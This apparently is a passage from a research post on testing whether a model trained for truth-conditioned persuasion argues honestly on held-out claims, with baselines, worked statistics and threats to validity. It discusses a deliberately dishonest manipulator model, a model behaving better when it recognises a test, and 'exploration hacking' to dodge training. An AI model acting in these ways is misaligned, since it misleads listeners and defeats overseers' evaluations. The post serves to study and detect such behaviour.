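Comparing the trained model with the untrained one shows what training changed. The most important comparison is with a model trained on persuasion alone, which is rewarded for moving the listener toward whichever side it argues, as the prosecutors were. True claims often have better evidence behind them, and even an unprincipled persuader may benefit from that, so only an improvement beyond this model's can be due to the truth condition.

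A model trained on accuracy alone earns reward for plain correct answers and never argues during training. If it argued as honestly on held-out claims as the truth-conditioned model, practice at honest persuasion would have added nothing, and trainers would not need to simulate listeners.

Researchers train the last model with the truth-conditioned reward, but first shuffle the labels among the claims in each topic. Canavan and colleagues also included a baseline with randomly assigned labels. The shuffled labels carry no information about which claims are true, so any gain must be a side effect of training. Side effects can be large. For example, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made censored models more truthful.

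Researchers should also include a model they know is dishonest, such as the one Finnveden's red team would build. If the experts can't distinguish its arguments from the others, their good grades for the truth-conditioned model are very little evidence that it argues honestly. Building the dishonest model carries some risk, since it would be a capable manipulator. Researchers would need to keep it secure and tell participants afterwards what it had misled them about.

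### What each result would rule out

Each of the five habits that could earn full or nearly full reward on labeled claims predicts something different on held-out ones:

| Habit | What it predicts on held-out claims | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest arguing | The chosen side matches the model's plain answer, and the argument is fair | The model often argues against its plain answers or leaves out important facts |
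| Label prediction | The model picks the side that labelers would pick, even where they are wrong | It argues for the correct answer where most labelers would be wrong |
| Selective honesty | Honesty drops when a claim looks like a matter of opinion | Its honesty is the same under both introductions |
| Advocacy | It picks sides without regard to truth and argues equally well for either | It picks true sides far more often than chance |
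| Misleading toward the truth | The side is right, but the support is misleading | Experts find its arguments as fair as those of a careful human expert |

To test for label prediction, researchers would ask people similar to the original labelers to label the held-out claims, then look at the claims on which these new labelers disagree with the experts. They should keep only the claims that the model answered correctly before the persuasion training. If it had answered a claim incorrectly, arguing for the wrong answer later could be a mistake rather than label prediction.

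These results are rarely all-or-nothing. If a model argued for the correct answer on 70% of the claims that labelers get wrong, it couldn't be only predicting labels, but it could still be doing so much of the time. Passing the test for selective honesty rules out only the cue that researchers varied. The model could still depend on another, such as the length of the listener's messages.

### A worked example

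Suppose the test produces these average signed belief shifts when the models choose their own sides:

| Model | New claims on familiar topics | Claims on held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Persuasion alone | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Truth-conditioned | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The transfer ratio is the gain on held-out topics divided by the gain on familiar ones:

(0.06 − 0.04) / (0.18 − 0.04) = 0.02 / 0.14 ≈ 0.14.

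About a seventh of the improvement carried over to held-out topics. The fraction falls to about 0.09 when the comparison is with the model trained on persuasion alone, because some of the gain didn't depend on the truth condition. The truth-conditioned model is ahead of that model by 0.11 on familiar topics and 0.01 on held-out ones.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to generalize, because the held-out topics may be harder to argue about. To check, researchers could train another copy directly on different claims from those topics. If that copy reached only 0.09, its gain would be 0.05, and the original model's gain of 0.02 would be 40% of that. This is the same idea as the "performance gap recovered" metric in weak-to-strong studies.

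The average shift can also hide harm. A model that moves every listener 0.06 toward the truth has the same average shift as one that moves half of them 0.20 toward it and the other half 0.08 away. The second model misleads half its listeners, so researchers should also report how often listeners move away from the truth.

A high ratio wouldn't show that a model is honest either, since a model that chooses true sides but invents evidence for them could have a ratio close to 1. Researchers need the experts' grades to tell such a model from an honest one.

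### How many claims the test needs

Belief shifts vary a lot from one conversation to the next, so a gain of 0.02 is easy to miss. Suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.30 and each model argues about its own random sample of held-out claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² / 0.02² ≈ 3,500 claims per model.

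The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, known as the test's power. The number of claims needed grows quickly as the gain shrinks. Detecting the 0.01 difference between the truth-conditioned model and the one trained on persuasion alone would take about 14,000 claims per model.

Pairing reduces these numbers. If both models argue about the same claims, researchers can subtract one model's shift from the other's on each claim, which removes much of the variation caused by some claims being easier to argue than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions. If the two models' shifts have a correlation of ρ, the number of claims is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, about 1,770 claims are enough, and at ρ = 0.8, about 700. (Miller's own example puts the reduction in variance at a third for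 a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.)

Repeating the conversation about each claim also reduces the number of claims needed. Miller separates the variation between questions from the randomness in a model's answers, which averages out over repeated attempts. Suppose the variance of 0.09 in the example consists of 0.05 from differences between claims and 0.04 from randomness in the conversations, and that the two models' average shifts on each claim have a correlation of 0.9. With one conversation per claim, researchers again need about 1,770 claims. With four, they need about 590. This takes more conversations in total, but simulated conversations cost less than expert answers.

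Human listeners are affordable at this scale. Barnes's estimate works out to about $3.30 per ten-minute conversation. At that rate, having five models each argue about 1,770 claims would cost about $30,000, not counting the experts.

Withholding whole topics increases the number of claims the test needs, because claims on the same topic are not independent. A model that argues well about tax law will do well on most of the tax claims. Miller found that on one reading test, accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average.

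It is better to draw claims from many small topics than from a few large ones. Suppose 1,770 claims come from 20 topics, about 88 from each, and the differences between the two models have a correlation of just 0.02 within a topic. Researchers would need about 2.7 times as many claims, or roughly 4,800. With 18 claims per topic, they would need only about 2,400, spread over about 130 topics.

*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how many test items are needed to detect a given difference in accuracy. Under its standard formula, detecting an increase from 70% to 75% in how often a model picks the correct side would take about 1,250 claims per model if the models' results aren't paired claim by claim. The library also corrects for making many comparisons at once. This matters here because five models make ten pairs, and one pair could easily differ by luck.

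*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. The paper also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. When standard errors are understated that much, a gain that looks real could easily be chance, so a null test is worth the extra conversations.

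### What can spoil the test

The answers to held-out claims may have leaked into the model's training text. A model trained on a study's results could argue for the right side without generalizing. Forecasts and claims about private results protect best against this, and comparing the model's performance on them with its performance on older public claims would show how much leakage matters.

Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on what happened next, which Finnveden calls "past-casting". He notes that this is difficult because people update old web pages in ways that reveal later events. Past-casting also doesn't work with human listeners, who already know what happened, so experiments with people on real forecasts have to start early.

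Expert answers can be wrong too. If 10% of the held-out answers are wrong at random, the measured gain shrinks by a fifth, from 0.02 to 0.016. Researchers would then need about 5,500 claims per model instead of 3,500. If the answers for familiar topics were all correct, the transfer ratio would fall from 0.14 to 0.11 even though the model behaved the same.

Mistakes that experts share are worse, because they can make an honest model look dishonest and a model that only predicts the labels look honest. Two panels from different schools of thought would catch some of these mistakes. Researchers should keep the claims on which the panels disagree and report those results separately, because these claims are the most like the contested ones they care about.

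Graders' opinions can have a similar effect. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* recommends questions on which graders have no preconceptions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, rather than whether to legalize guns. This should make grades fairer, but it leaves out the subjects on which people most need an honest speaker.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A numbered list of claims with a request to persuade someone is easier to recognize as a test than a manager's request for advice. Researchers can place the claims in realistic conversations and have a separate copy of the model identify which ones look like tests. If the model argues more honestly in the conversations that the copy identifies, its scores overstate how honest it would be outside tests. Finding no difference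 is only mildly reassuring, because the copy may not report every sign of a test that it detects.

A model could hold back during training as well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe "exploration hacking", where a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training can't reinforce it. If the model trained on persuasion alone did this, it would look less manipulative than it could be, and the truth condition would get credit for a difference it hadn't caused. Buhl and colleagues say there is no reliable way to rule this out yet, but they are optimistic about finding one.

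### From held-out claims to unlabeled ones

Even a perfect version of this test can score a model only on claims that have answers. Researchers would still have to infer that the model is equally honest about claims without answers, however many held-out claims they tested. Canavan and colleagues warn that methods for use without labels can fail silently for this reason. A method can do well on the available benchmarks and still fail where nobody can check.

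There is still a good argument for making the inference. The model has access only to the claim, the listener and the conversation, so it can't detect whether a researcher has the answer on file. If it argues honestly about held-out claims that look exactly like unlabeled ones, it has no way to single out the unlabeled ones and argue differently about them. Forecasts are especially close to unlabeled claims, because nobody has the answer when the model makes its argument.

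This argument holds only to the extent that the held-out claims resemble the unlabeled ones. Researchers can imitate the wording of unlabeled claims, but some of those claims also differ in substance. They may have less evidence behind them, or informed people may weigh the same evidence differently. Moral questions may have no answer at all, and no held-out claim can match them in that respect. Buhl and colleagues, writing about a different training method, limit their safety argument to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments.

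A series of tests, each a little further from the training claims, would strengthen the inference. Suppose a model is equally honest on new claims about familiar topics, on unfamiliar topics, on claims that look like opinions, and on forecasts that resolve after one, six and twelve months. It would then be reasonable to expect similar honesty on a forecast about the next three years. If its honesty declines at each step, the best guess is that it declines further beyond the last one. A sudden drop at any step would be worse, because another could occur just beyond the last test.

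The inference is also stronger when it rests on measurements that don't require knowing the correct answer. Even for a question about what someone owes their parents, researchers can check whether a model's argument agrees with the answer it gives when asked directly, whether its sources exist and whether it mentions the best evidence against its side. They could first run these checks on held-out claims to see how well the checks predict the experts' grades, then use them on unlabeled claims. This still assumes that the checks work equally well on unlabeled claims, but that is a narrower assumption than trusting the model outright.

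Buhl and colleagues suggest combining independent arguments for a model's safety, so that the overall case can be decent even if each argument has flaws. For honest persuasion, evidence from inside the model could supplement its scores and the experts' grades. But these sources of evidence have to be able to fail separately. If the same people labeled the training claims, wrote the held-out answers and graded the arguments, one shared misconception could affect all three.

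Further training after the test, such as on users' ratings, could make the results out of date, so developers would need to repeat the test after each round. They could also record what the model argues about unresolved questions in ordinary use, and score those arguments as the answers become known.
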